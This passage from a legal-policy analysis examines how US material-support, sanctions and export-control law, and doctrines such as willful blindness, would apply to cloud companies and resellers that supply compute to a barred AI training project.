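Defendants kept losing after judges switched to the stricter test. The few successful challenges were also weaker than they look. In the one early First Amendment success, a Florida judge avoided striking the law down by reading an intent requirement into it, and Congress ruled out that reading in 2004. The Supreme Court reversed one of the two early vagueness successes, the Humanitarian Law Project's own victory in the Ninth Circuit.

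Both later successes came from one case, *Al Haramain*, a civil suit over the Oregon branch of a Saudi charity. The Treasury had labeled the branch a terrorist organization and frozen its assets. A local nonprofit wanted to hold a press conference with it to protest. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the government could not forbid this, partly because the branch was at least in some respects a domestic organization.

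The leading case on the other side is *United States v. Mehanna* (2013). Tarek Mehanna had gone to Yemen to look for a terrorist training camp and later translated al-Qaeda material for a sympathetic website, but he had no direct contact with al-Qaeda. The First Circuit upheld his conviction based on the Yemen trip and his statements about jihad, and did not decide whether the translations counted as coordinated. Bricker found that four of the five later terrorism cases citing *Mehanna* followed it and the fifth was neutral. Only two of the nine citing *Al Haramain* followed that ruling, while five distinguished it.

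The numbers are too small to measure a trend in success rates, and they don't measure how many people gave up lawful work out of fear. Judging by them, though, a supplier who relies on a constitutional defense will probably lose. One of the earlier cases is fairly close to chip smuggling, in which customs agents or police find physical goods. Officers at Detroit's airport found night-vision goggles and other equipment in the suitcase of Fawzi Assi, who admitted the equipment was going to Hezbollah. In 2006 a federal judge rejected his argument that the charge violated freedom of association, reasoning that advocating a cause is very different from donating material support.

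### Are rented chips property or a service?

Chips and cloud computing are almost certainly either property or services, and the material-support statute covers both. A chip that a dealer sells is tangible property. A cloud company that rents out chips runs jobs on the customer's instructions for pay, which fits the dictionary definition of "service" that Chief Justice Roberts used, "the performance of work commanded or paid for by another". Floor space in a data center could also count as "facilities".

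The distinction between coordinated and independent acts will rarely help a compute supplier. Roberts observed that nobody can provide lodging or weapons independently of the group that receives them, and the same is true of chip time. The open question about intermediaries matters more, because in the hypothetical rental a reseller and a shell company stand between the cloud company and the laboratory. *Mehanna* suggests that courts may not require direct contact.

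The distinction between independent and coordinated activity would matter for technical advice. An engineer who publishes a faster training method for anyone to use acts independently. If the same engineer tunes the barred laboratory's software at its request, that work is "expert advice or assistance", and the more demanding First Amendment test applies.

A drafter could avoid this by limiting the offense to hardware and access, but the law would then not cover technical advice that increases a laboratory's computing power. If the laboratory gets 40% of its 1,000 chips' theoretical performance and an engineer helps raise this to 50%, it gains as much computing as it would from 250 more chips. Congress could cover such advice in a separate clause that applies only if the adviser knows or intends that it will help a forbidden training run. This is close to Breyer's test, and it would be much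 easier to defend than a ban on all technical conversation with a listed project.

### Does renting compute free other resources?

Holder can carry over to compute, even if the laboratory uses the rented chips only for harmless work. Suppose the laboratory owns 2,000 chips and uses half to forecast the weather and half for the forbidden run. It rents 1,000 more for the forecasts and moves its own forecasting chips to the forbidden run. The cloud company's meters record 90 days of weather forecasting, but the forbidden run now has twice as many chips and could finish in about half the time.

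Metering therefore addresses only part of the majority's argument. It can show that the rented chips were not used for anything forbidden, which nobody could show about money given to the PKK, but not what the laboratory did on its other machines. If the laboratory has no other machines, the rental cannot free any chips for forbidden work, and the argument is much weaker. Officials could license harmless rentals in such cases, or where inspectors can monitor all of a laboratory's compute.

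The House committee's point that support frees an equal sum for terrorism is true of a gift, but a laboratory that pays $4.32 million for chip time has that much less to spend on other things. It benefits only to the extent that the chips are worth more to it than they cost. If chips are plentiful and any supplier will sell, the benefit from one rental may be small. If most suppliers obey the ban, the one that breaks it provides something the laboratory can hardly buy elsewhere, so the argument for punishing a paid supplier gets stronger as compliance improves. The committee's reasoning fits free credits and steep discounts well because they are closer to gifts.

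The majority's other two reasons, legitimacy and relations with allies, apply to compute to different degrees. Renting servers to a laboratory lends it little legitimacy, although a contract with a famous cloud company might reassure investors. The worry about allies would apply strongly if a treaty barred the project, because other countries would resent American companies for supplying something everyone had agreed to stop.

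*Al Haramain* suggests that the argument that support frees up a recipient's other resources fails when those resources are already frozen. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that joint advocacy could not free money for terrorism because the Treasury had already frozen all of the charity's assets. Likewise, renting a laboratory computing time for weather forecasts cannot free its own chips for other work if the authorities have sealed them all. A government can seal chips far more easily at home than abroad, so it has less need for a total ban on supplying domestic projects.

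### Could training a model be protected speech?

A laboratory could argue that a language model produces text, so cutting off the compute to train one is like cutting off a newspaper's paper and ink. The cloud company could likewise compare itself to the newspaper's printer. This argument isn't frivolous, since a rule aimed at printing presses can suppress speech even if it doesn't refer to the content of what they print.

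Its weakness is that the 2010 majority looked at what triggers the crime, which for the Humanitarian Law Project was the content of its lessons. Under an offense that counts operations, the trigger is 10^25 operations without a permit, whether the model writes editorials or predicts the shapes of proteins. Such an offense is closer to the one in *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Court upheld a general ban on destroying draft cards as applied to a man who had burned his in protest. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most, which would require the government to show that the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and did not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In *Kadi v. Geithner* (2012), a federal trial court used this test for money transfers to listed organizations, the one exception to strict scrutiny in Bricker's later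 cases.

The safest trigger for the law is a count of operations, and defining the forbidden project by its abilities would be riskier. Part of the Sanders–Casar definition depends on what an AI system could plan. For a language model, planning is largely producing words, and the Holder majority treated a ban on teaching a "specific skill" as a ban based on content. A law triggered by a model's ability to explain how to build a weapon might therefore face the same demanding test. The law could still pass, but the government would need better evidence.

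A list of barred projects has a different weakness, which is that officials could add a project for an improper reason. If they listed a laboratory because its chatbot criticized the president, the ban would punish a viewpoint, even if the statute looked neutral. The laboratory itself would need a quick way to raise that objection.

### Would courts defer over a domestic project?

Courts would probably defer less to the government over a domestic AI company than they did over the PKK. Cole gives three reasons for courts to be more skeptical of bans on speech and association with domestic groups. Such groups are closer to the self-government that the First Amendment protects, officials have more reason to silence them because they can compete for power, and the government can inspect, freeze or prosecute them directly. The first two reasons apply only weakly to an AI company that just wants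 to buy chips, but the third applies fully, because a government that can shut down a data center in Virginia has less reason to prosecute the company that leases out the building.

However, these arguments concern speech and association. If a compute offense regulates only the supply of hardware and access, courts may never have to answer the question that the majority reserved about domestic groups. Courts generally uphold economic regulation on modest evidence, so deference to the government would decide a case mainly if the offense covered technical advice, or if a laboratory showed that officials had barred it for its views.

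In those cases the government would have to defend its account of the danger. The PKK and the Tamil Tigers had already killed thousands of people, and the dispute was only about whether peaceful help would contribute to more killing. A barred AI project may have harmed nobody, and experts may disagree about whether it ever would. The majority's reasoning about prevention would help the government, since it allowed for threats that are hard to assess in advance. But the Court was stricter about evidence in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it struck down a ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the evidence that the games made children violent was too weak. *Brown* involved neither foreign relations nor national security. A dispute over a dangerous AI project in California would fall somewhere between *Brown* and *Humanitarian Law Project*.

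Congress could improve the government's chances by holding hearings and making specific findings. Cole contrasts the detailed record that Congress compiled on the Communist Party with its one-sentence finding in 1996 about every foreign group that engages in terrorism. A similar finding about all compute supplied to barred developers would be hard to defend when applied to a conglomerate. A finding that a developer can use rented chips and its own interchangeably would be much easier to support, and engineers could testify to it.

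## When does a seller of an ordinary service knowingly support a customer's wrongdoing?

Even if Congress makes findings about compute in general, a prosecutor must still prove what a particular supplier knew. That is hardest with companies that sell the same service to everyone. In three unanimous decisions since 2023, the Supreme Court has held that such companies aren't liable for their customers' wrongs merely because they know some customers misuse what they sell. But all three were civil cases about helping someone else do wrong. Under a crime modeled on section 2339B, a cloud company that knows it is renting chips to a barred laboratory would be guilty even if it treats every customer alike.

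### What the supplier has to know

A supplier might know that it is providing compute, who the real customer is, that the customer is barred, and what the compute is for. All the crimes in the table below require the supplier to know that it is providing compute. Section 2339A leaves out the word "knowingly" before "provides", but the Congressional Research Service explains that this makes no practical difference, because anyone who knows that their support will go toward a terrorist crime also knows that they are providing it.

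The laws differ on the other facts. The table's last row refers to BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under that policy, an exporter may need a license to sell chips to a foreign cloud provider if the exporter knows that the provider will train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

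| Law | Must know who the real customer is? | Must know that the customer is barred? | Must know what the support is for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2339A | No | No | Yes |
| Section 2339B | Yes | Yes, or that it engages in terrorism | No |
| Sanctions crime under IEEPA | Yes | Yes, and that the dealing is unlawful | Usually no |
| Sanctions civil penalty | No | No | No |
| BIS policy on AI training | Only where it or its parent has its headquarters | No | Yes |

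BIS has narrowed the question of a customer's identity for chip exports. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a license requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, even if the customer itself is somewhere else. An exporter selling to a company in Singapore therefore has to find out who ultimately owns it, but doesn't need to know its full history.

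### Willful blindness

In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court decided when a company that deliberately avoids learning a fact counts as knowing it. SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a deep fryer whose outer surface stayed cool. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying. He missed SEB's patent and wrote that Pentalpha's fryer infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha supplied the copies to Sunbeam, an American competitor of SEB.

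The lower court had held Pentalpha liable for "deliberate indifference to a known risk" that a patent existed. The Supreme Court agreed that Pentalpha was liable but applied a stricter test. According to Perkins Coie's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A*, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must deliberately act to avoid learning it. Pentalpha met the second condition by withholding information from its own lawyer.

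The two conditions protect different suppliers. A careless supplier that never suspects wrongdoing does not meet the first, even if a sensible person would have been suspicious. A supplier that suspects the truth and carries on may not meet the second, because doing nothing is not clearly a deliberate action.

This was a patent case, but the Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law, where nearly all the federal appeals courts already used it. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness isn't knowledge. He also objected that the Court seemed to be approving the doctrine for every federal crime that requires knowledge without having heard from criminal defense lawyers. Still, if a compute statute says "knowingly" without defining it, a cloud company should expect courts to apply the majority's test.

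### The broader definition in export law

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes and enforces, define knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will come about (15 CFR 772.1). BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. Avoidance is therefore one way to prove knowledge under the EAR, whereas *Global-Tech* makes it a separate requirement.

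Suppose a compliance officer at the cloud company thinks there is an 80% chance that the shell company is a front for the barred laboratory. She approves the rental and makes no effort either to find out or to avoid finding out. She very likely has knowledge under the EAR, and arguably doesn't under *Global-Tech*. If she thinks the chance is 20%, she may be reckless but probably has no knowledge under either test. (Neither test gives a percentage, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

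The export definition of knowledge also covers future events, which matters for chip sellers because any misuse by their customers happens after delivery. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* reads BIS's May 2025 documents as preparation for more cases of this kind. The law firm also thinks that training AI models "for or on behalf of" a Chinese company includes training them for it indirectly. On that reading, an exporter that knew about the laboratory could not use the shell company as a defense.

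The export definition seems acceptable for a crime with a 20-year maximum sentence if it adds one exception from the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal laws. Under the code, a person who is aware of a high probability that something is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. Without that exception, jurors might convict a gullible salesperson because they themselves would not have believed the reseller.

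### Warning signs in a cloud rental

Prosecutors usually have to prove awareness from circumstances, and BIS publishes lists of "red flags" that make this easier. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) has eleven for advanced chips. BIS wrote them for exporters of hardware, and some make sense only for goods, such as a freight forwarder listed as the final recipient. The following ones also work for a cloud company checking who wants to rent:

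| Red flag in the BIS guidance | What it could look like in the rental |
|---|---|
| The customer has little or no online presence, or its English and non-English websites differ suspiciously | The shell has no website |
| The seller can't determine where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, or the customer won't say | The reseller won't say who owns its client |
| The customer shares an address with a party on a government list, or has a similar one | The shell's office is next door to the laboratory |
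| The end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company | The shell uses a mailbox service |
| A customer that sells cloud services can't affirm that its own users are not headquartered in China | The reseller can't affirm that its client has no link to a barred project |

The last of these is the only red flag that refers directly to cloud services. Another is a buyer that can't confirm its data center has the power, cooling and space to run the chips. That would help a chip seller spot a fake data center, but not a cloud company, which already knows its own data center can run them.

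BIS also treats customers as suspicious if they bought no advanced chips before October 2022, when the export controls began, or bought far more afterwards. This would be weak evidence in a compute case, because many honest AI companies didn't exist in 2022, and most that already existed have bought far more chips since.

The guidance recommends checking when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its line of business fits the order. A customer's unwillingness to sign the requested statements may itself be a red flag. BIS also advises extra scrutiny of data centers of 10 megawatts or more, which is enough to power six or seven thousand H100s. The hypothetical rental would use perhaps a sixth of that, so a check based only on the data center's size could easily miss it.

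Under BIS's older "Know Your Customer" guidance, a seller can generally rely on what its customer tells it unless it sees red flags, in which case it must ask questions and resolve the doubts before going ahead. A red flag doesn't prove knowledge, and a seller that asks about it and gets a plausible, documented answer is in a much better position than one that leaves the question open.

### Why serving the general public was not enough

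In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a suit against Twitter, Facebook and Google by the family of one of the 39 people an ISIS gunman killed at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family sued under a 2016 law that lets victims recover damages from anyone who aids an act of international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, but removed too few of its posts and recommended others to interested users.

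Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the Court, accepted that the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's enterprise, but concluded that they had not knowingly given substantial help to the attack. They had treated ISIS like any other user, and the family didn't allege that the gunman had planned the shooting on their platforms. The family also identified no legal duty to cut off customers who use a service for illicit purposes. Courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so strong proof of one can make up for weaker proof of the other, but the Court required strong proof of both when a company had merely failed to act.

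*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) extended this reasoning to goods. Mexico had sued American gun makers for supplying dealers who sold to cartel traffickers. Federal law shields gun makers from most such suits, so Mexico had to show that they had aided the dealers' crimes. Justice Elena Kagan found that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales the gun makers had assisted. The gun makers sold to distributors, who supplied many dealers, and knowing that some dealers break the law was not enough.

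Kagan contrasted the gun makers with the drug company in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), whose conspiracy conviction the Court had upheld. That company sold a small-town doctor enough morphine for 400 doses a day and used discounts to encourage large orders. A chip maker that knows that some distributors' chips end up with smugglers is more like the gun makers. A cloud company renting 1,000 chips to a one-client reseller could look more like the drug company, especially if it offers a discount for renting 2,000.

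In 2026 the Court went further, in *Cox v. Sony*. Cox, an internet provider, received more than 160,000 notices of suspected piracy by its subscribers, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox kept serving many of the accounts, and a jury awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion. As Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) reported, the Court held that Cox was not liable, because it hadn't intended customers to use its service for piracy.

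Under the ruling, a plaintiff can show that intent only by proving that the seller induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept liability for aiding and abetting available, according to Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music*. Cox had notices about particular accounts, which were more specific than the social-media companies' general knowledge that ISIS was among their users, but the notices still weren't enough to show intent.

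If the *Cox* rule applied to compute, a cloud company could learn the laboratory's name on day 40 and leave the chips running without liability, because it would not have induced the barred training and ordinary rented chips are not tailored to it. A drafter who wants to punish that company should therefore avoid words such as "aids" or "contributes to" and make providing compute a crime in itself.

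### How far these cases bear on direct provision

The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* notes that the narrow reading of "aiding and abetting" in *Taamneh* contrasts sharply with the broad reading of "material support" in *Humanitarian Law Project*. The contrast makes sense because the two laws define different wrongs. The Alassaf family had to connect the companies to one shooting in Istanbul, but a prosecutor under section 2339B only has to prove that the defendant knowingly supplied the group.

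The civil cases could still influence a criminal court. A company with a billion accounts may know that some belong to ISIS without knowing which, and a judge might well require knowledge of a particular account before finding that the company "knowingly provides" a service to it. A judge might also doubt that failing to close an account counts as providing a service. Those arguments would help a cloud company that rents out single chips by the hour to anybody with a credit card much more than one that negotiated a $4.32 million contract and keeps running the chips and billing for them. A stop-and-report duty modeled on the banks' would also create the duty to act that was missing in *Taamneh*.

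### Lafarge

In October 2022 the French cement maker Lafarge and its Syrian subsidiary pleaded guilty in federal court in Brooklyn to conspiring to support ISIS and the al-Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's branch in Syria. Prosecutors said they had never charged a corporation with this crime before.

In 2013 and 2014, Lafarge and its subsidiary paid ISIS and the al-Nusrah Front about $5.92 million through intermediaries to keep a cement plant in northern Syria open during the civil war. They made monthly "donations", bought raw materials from ISIS-controlled suppliers, and eventually paid ISIS according to how much cement they sold. Executives knew which groups they were negotiating with, and used false invoices and personal email accounts to hide the arrangement. The subsidiary took in about $70.3 million in sales. The companies agreed to pay $777.78 million in fines and forfeiture, about eleven times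 that revenue.

Nobody suggested that Lafarge's managers shared ISIS's aims. They wanted to sell cement, much as the cloud company wants to rent out chips, and their profit motive was no defense. Lafarge is an easy case in other ways, because its managers knew they were dealing with ISIS and paid it. A cloud company receives money from its customer and may never learn the laboratory's name. Lafarge pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide here either whether strong suspicion would have been enough.

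In France, the dispute over knowledge did go to trial. A Paris court tried Lafarge and eight people in November and December 2025 on charges that included financing terrorism. One defendant, former chief executive Bruno Lafont, denied knowing about the payments. The court was due to give judgment in April 2026.

### The rental in three versions

Suppose first that the reseller has been in business for six years and has a clean record. It names its client and states in writing that the client designs proteins and has no connection to a barred project. The client has a convincing website and a real office. The protein business is a front, but the cloud company has checked the list and has no reason to doubt the reseller's account. The cloud company lacks knowledge under every test and could be penalized only under strict liability.

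In a second version, the client is five weeks old, uses a mailbox service and has no website, and the reseller won't say who owns it. The company's screening software raises an alert on day 3. If nobody opens the alert, the company has been negligent, but neither test is met because no employee has formed a belief about the client. If a compliance officer reads the alert, concludes that the client is probably the barred laboratory and closes the alert without asking any questions, she has knowledge as the EAR define it. A prosecutor using *Global-Tech* would have to argue that she closed the alert deliberately to avoid learning the truth. That argument might succeed, but a defense lawyer would respond that she closed it out of laziness.

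These signs suggest that the client is hiding something, but not that it is the barred laboratory. It might be a start-up keeping its plans from competitors, or a firm dodging taxes. To convict under the list draft, a jury would need some reason to think the company connected the shell with a barred project, such as a shared address or a familiar name on a payment.

Now suppose a sales manager reads the same alert and tells a colleague that the client is "almost certainly" the laboratory. He then tells his staff to stop asking about ownership and deletes the question from the order form. He has met both conditions of *Global-Tech*, as his remark and the deleted question show. In its Know Your Customer guidance, BIS warns companies against a very similar practice, which is telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing the end use or end user. Since the manager acted within his job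 and for the company's benefit, the company would be in serious legal trouble too.

A manager who bans questions for a different reason may be innocent. For example, if he tells staff never to ask about models because customers worry about trade secrets, and he suspects nobody in particular, the first condition is not met.

The second version is likely the most common, and a crime that requires knowledge covers it badly. The better remedy is probably a separate duty to ask, with civil penalties, so that leaving an alert unopened or an ownership form blank is itself a violation. Export law has been moving this way. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) makes licensing of some chip exports to China conditional on the recipient using "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*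 (2026), requires data centers and chip exporters to perform robust due diligence on their customers, including on indirect ownership.

### Providers that cannot see the workload

Many cloud companies can see little of what their customers run. In a "bare-metal" rental, the customer controls all the software on the machine. Confidential computing encrypts the data even while the chip is working on it, so the machine's owner can't read it. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this protection.

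Such a provider can still often recognize a large training run from its meters. Support requests may also be evidence, since a customer who asks for help synchronizing 1,000 chips is probably running one large computation. But the provider can't easily tell whether the run has a permit, or how much computing the customer has bought elsewhere. Those are the facts that matter in the invented rental, because the rental is too small to reach the threshold on its own.

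Selling encrypted rentals is not in itself willful blindness. A company that has offered encryption to everyone for years didn't do so to avoid learning about this laboratory. It would be different if a manager moved one suspicious customer onto encrypted machines after an engineer started asking questions.

The simplest way for a provider to learn the end use is to ask. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, came with advice to do so. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), cloud providers that might otherwise be aiding a violation were to ask whether the customer intended to export its model. A barred laboratory will lie, but a signed false statement helps to convict the person who signed it and protects a provider that had no reason to disbelieve it.

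The government can also give a provider the required knowledge by writing to it. BIS can already inform an individual company that a particular transaction needs a license, and a compute law could let officials send a notice naming the account, the laboratory behind it and the reason for the suspicion. A provider that kept the chips running after that could hardly claim not to know, even if all the data on the machines was encrypted. The timing of the notice would matter less for a provider than for a seller. Morrison Foerster explain that the November rule depends on what an exporter knows at the time of the transaction, but also covers later transfers when a data center changes whom it serves.

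Such a notice would have to be specific. Cox received tens of thousands of piracy notices, far too many to investigate one by one. If officials sent cloud companies automated warnings on that scale, receiving a warning would soon be poor evidence that anyone at the company believed it.

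## How do sanctions penalties separate honest mistakes from crimes?

The sanctions statute, IEEPA, allows civil penalties for honest mistakes but reserves prison for willful violations. Having both levels would suit a compute law well, because civil penalties would cover careless suppliers, whom a crime requiring knowledge would miss. But a compute law would have to be more lenient with small customers than IEEPA is, and IEEPA probably can't cover an entirely American project.

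### The sums and the time limits

Section 1705 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful to violate a sanctions rule, to attempt or conspire to do so, or to cause a violation. A civil penalty does not require intent or knowledge, so an honest mistake can lead to one. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The criminal penalty applies only to someone who acts "willfully".

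Agencies normally adjust the fixed sum for inflation every January. OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) raised it to $377,700, and that figure still applies in 2026. The adjustment depends on October consumer price data, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics could not produce for 2025 because of a government shutdown. White House budget director Vought (2026) therefore told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

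The export-control statute, ECRA, has nearly identical penalties in section 4819 of the same title of the U.S. Code. Baker McKenzie's *Annual Increase in Civil Monetary Penalties for OFAC, State, Commerce, and DOE* covers the 2025 adjustments for both laws.

| | IEEPA (section 1705) | ECRA (section 4819) |
|---|---|---|
| Civil maximum in 2026, per violation | $377,700 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater | $374,474 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater |
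| Fault needed for a civil penalty | None in the statute | None in the statute |
| Criminal maximum | $1 million and 20 years in prison | $1 million and 20 years in prison |
| Fault needed for a crime | Willfulness | Willfulness |
| Time limit for bringing a case | 10 years | 5 years, under general federal law |

Congress set the ten-year time limit for bringing IEEPA cases in April 2024. The limit would help in compute cases, since investigators may need years to trace a shell company to its owner. OFAC now requires companies to keep records of sanctioned dealings for ten years to match, and a cloud company that deletes its usage logs after a few months might be unable to show what a customer did.

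The cloud company in the hypothetical rental charged $4.32 million, so the maximum civil penalty is twice that, $8.64 million. Before October 2007, the maximum would have been $50,000, about 1% of the price, which a company could have treated as a cost of doing business. OFAC usually fines companies much less than the maximum, especially when they report themselves.

That calculation treats the rental as one transaction. If the company billed $48,000 a day and OFAC treated each bill as a separate violation, twice each bill would be only $96,000, so the fixed sum of $377,700 would apply to each. Ninety violations would then come to about $34 million, almost four times as much for the same chips. A compute statute should define what counts as one violation, and the whole contract seems the most sensible unit.

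The limit on the criminal fine, by contrast, is too low. At $1 million, it is less than a quarter of what the cloud company earned from the rental. Another federal statute partly fixes this by letting courts fine an offender up to twice the gain from the crime.

### Does liability without fault make suppliers careful?

Some sanctions rules require fault, even though section 1705 does not. The Iran regulations, for example, cover sales to a buyer in a third country only if the seller knows or has reason to know that the goods are meant for Iran. Hughes Hubbard's *D.C. Circuit Affirms OFAC’s Broad Enforcement Authority on Exports to Iran* describes the case of Epsilon, a California car-stereo company that sold to a Dubai distributor called Asra. Asra's website and marketing material suggested that it dealt extensively in Iran, and for a time only there. The court agreed that Epsilon had reason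 to know its goods were meant for Iran, and OFAC didn't have to prove that they had arrived. But the court sent the decision on the last five of 39 shipments back to OFAC, because the agency had not explained why it discounted emails suggesting that Asra would sell those goods in Dubai.

"Reason to know" is close to a negligence standard. Under a rule like the one in the Iran sanctions, the cloud company would be liable if the shell's missing website and mailbox address should have alerted it. If the ban had no fault requirement, the company would be liable even if the laboratory had set up a convincing protein business with a real office.

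The argument for penalizing suppliers regardless of fault is that it gives them a reason to look for problems that no rule told them to look for, and the government doesn't have to argue about what a careful company would have noticed. Whether this works depends on the numbers. Suppose the cloud company makes a 25% profit on the rental, or $1.08 million, and one in 200 new clients of this kind is a front for a barred project. If the government caught every violation and always imposed the maximum penalty, the expected penalty would be $43,200. The company would still want the customer, but it would also want to pay $15,000 for a background check that exposed half of all fronts, because the check would cut the expected penalty by $21,600.

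If the government caught only one violation in four, the same check would save $5,400, so the company would skip it. Strict liability therefore makes suppliers careful only if they expect to be caught, and it can't replace a direct duty to check customers.

Small customers fare worse. Suppose a start-up rents one chip for 90 days, pays $4,320 and brings the company $1,080 in profit. The maximum penalty is either a fixed $377,700 or twice the price, whichever is greater, so here it is $377,700. At the same odds of one in 200, assuming certain detection and the maximum penalty, the expected penalty is almost $1,900. That exceeds the profit, so the company should turn the start-up away, even though it is no more suspicious than the client who wanted a thousand chips. If the maximum were always twice the price, the expected penalty would be about $43.

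These figures overstate the danger because OFAC rarely imposes the maximum for an honest mistake. But a supplier's lawyers may still plan for the worst case. Fear of sanctions penalties, along with money-laundering rules, has led banks to close the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms that work in sanctioned countries. A compute law could avoid most of this caution by dropping the fixed sum for small rentals, as long as it added up linked rentals so that a laboratory couldn't avoid the fixed sum by splitting a training run across a thousand small accounts.

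### What "willfully" means

In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court decided what a gun dealer must know to be guilty of "willfully" dealing without a federal license. Sillasse Bryan paid people in Ohio to buy pistols that he could not buy himself, and they lied on the paperwork. He told them he would file off the serial numbers, and he resold the guns on Brooklyn street corners known for drug dealing. Prosecutors had no evidence that he had heard of the licensing law. The Court upheld his conviction because he knew his conduct was unlawful, which was enough even if he didn't know which law he was breaking.

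The Court had required more for some technical crimes. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a tax case, prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew of his specific duty to file a return and count his wages as income. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a man paying off a casino debt had used cash to buy cashier's checks of under $10,000 each from different banks so that the banks would not report the transactions. Prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting up the purchases this way was illegal. Congress responded to *Ratzlaf* by removing the willfulness requirement from that crime the same year.

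Seyed Mousavi argued that the stricter rule applied to sanctions, so prosecutors had to prove he knew about OFAC's licensing requirement. He was an Iranian-born American who installed satellite television systems. In 2002 he agreed to help a Kuwaiti company, Al Mal, set up ventures in Iran. The work included bidding for a mobile-phone license and creating a bank. Al Mal promised him $50,000 plus commissions and wired him $45,040.

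The Ninth Circuit disagreed. In *USA v. Seyed Mousavi*, Judge Sandra Ikuta (2010) wrote that the government had to prove Mousavi knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew about the licensing requirement. She also rejected his argument that merely making an agreement with a Kuwaiti company broke no rule, because the regulation covered any transaction related to supplying services to Iran, directly or indirectly. Under similar wording, a cloud company could break the law by signing a contract with a reseller, even before supplying any compute, but it would be guilty of a crime only if it knew whom the contract would really serve.

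Other appeals courts have read IEEPA similarly. According to Sanction Law's *Seventh Circuit Makes Quick Work of Defendant’s “Willfulness” Jury Instruction*, the Seventh Circuit also followed *Bryan*, though defendants who did not know their conduct was illegal can still use that as a defense.

In his *Bryan* dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out that, on the majority's approach, Bryan could be guilty of unlicensed dealing even if the only illegal things he knew about were the false purchases or the missing serial numbers. The compute equivalent is a reseller who knowingly breaks the law by hiding a client's name to evade sales tax, but has never heard of barred projects. A statute can avoid convicting him of supplying a barred project by requiring proof that he knew such supply was unlawful. The jury instruction in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States of America versus Jalal Hajavi*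 (2025) was nearly that specific, since it referred to the prohibitions on exporting and re-exporting goods to Iran.

### How prosecutors prove it

Prosecutors rarely have a confession, so they rely on evidence of concealment, warnings and experience to show what a defendant knew. Mousavi reported total income of $11,152 for 2002 and none of the money from Al Mal. He also arranged pilgrims' trips to Iran. Because the embargo ruled out the direct route, the pilgrims needed visas through the Pakistani embassy and flights through other countries. Judge Ikuta concluded that a jury could infer from this evidence that Mousavi knew about the embargo.

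The tax return is good evidence, although people hide income for many reasons. The inference from Mousavi's background is weaker. Ikuta reasoned that a "sophisticated and politically connected businessman" who had worked in Iran would have known of the embargo, which comes close to convicting him for what someone like him should have known. In a compute case, a jury might make the same assumption about a broker just because he was born in China.

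The case against Hajavi was much stronger. He exported construction equipment from Florida, and in August 2014 a Commerce Department agent, Tina Korb, spent about 45 minutes explaining the rules to him. He told her he was well aware that he couldn't ship to Iran, and she warned him that he "can't self-blind" about his buyers. Agents later found a 2009 subpoena in his home about an earlier attempt to ship tractor parts to Iran. He had also prepared an invoice for selling a drill to a company in the United Arab Emirates, which supposedly resold it to his real customer in Tehran. The jury convicted him, the judge sentenced him to two years in prison, and the Eleventh Circuit affirmed.

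Korb's visit took the government an afternoon and made willfulness much easier to prove. Officials could do the same with compute by visiting every large cloud company and reseller, leaving a copy of the rules, and keeping a record of the meeting. This is practical because few firms can supply a thousand advanced chips at once.

### Suppliers who avoid legal advice

A supplier who never wondered whether a rental was legal did not act willfully, even if it was foolish not to wonder. Sparing that supplier prison seems acceptable, provided that the civil penalty still applies. It is harder to accept the same result for a manager who suspects that a deal is illegal and tells his staff not to call the lawyers.

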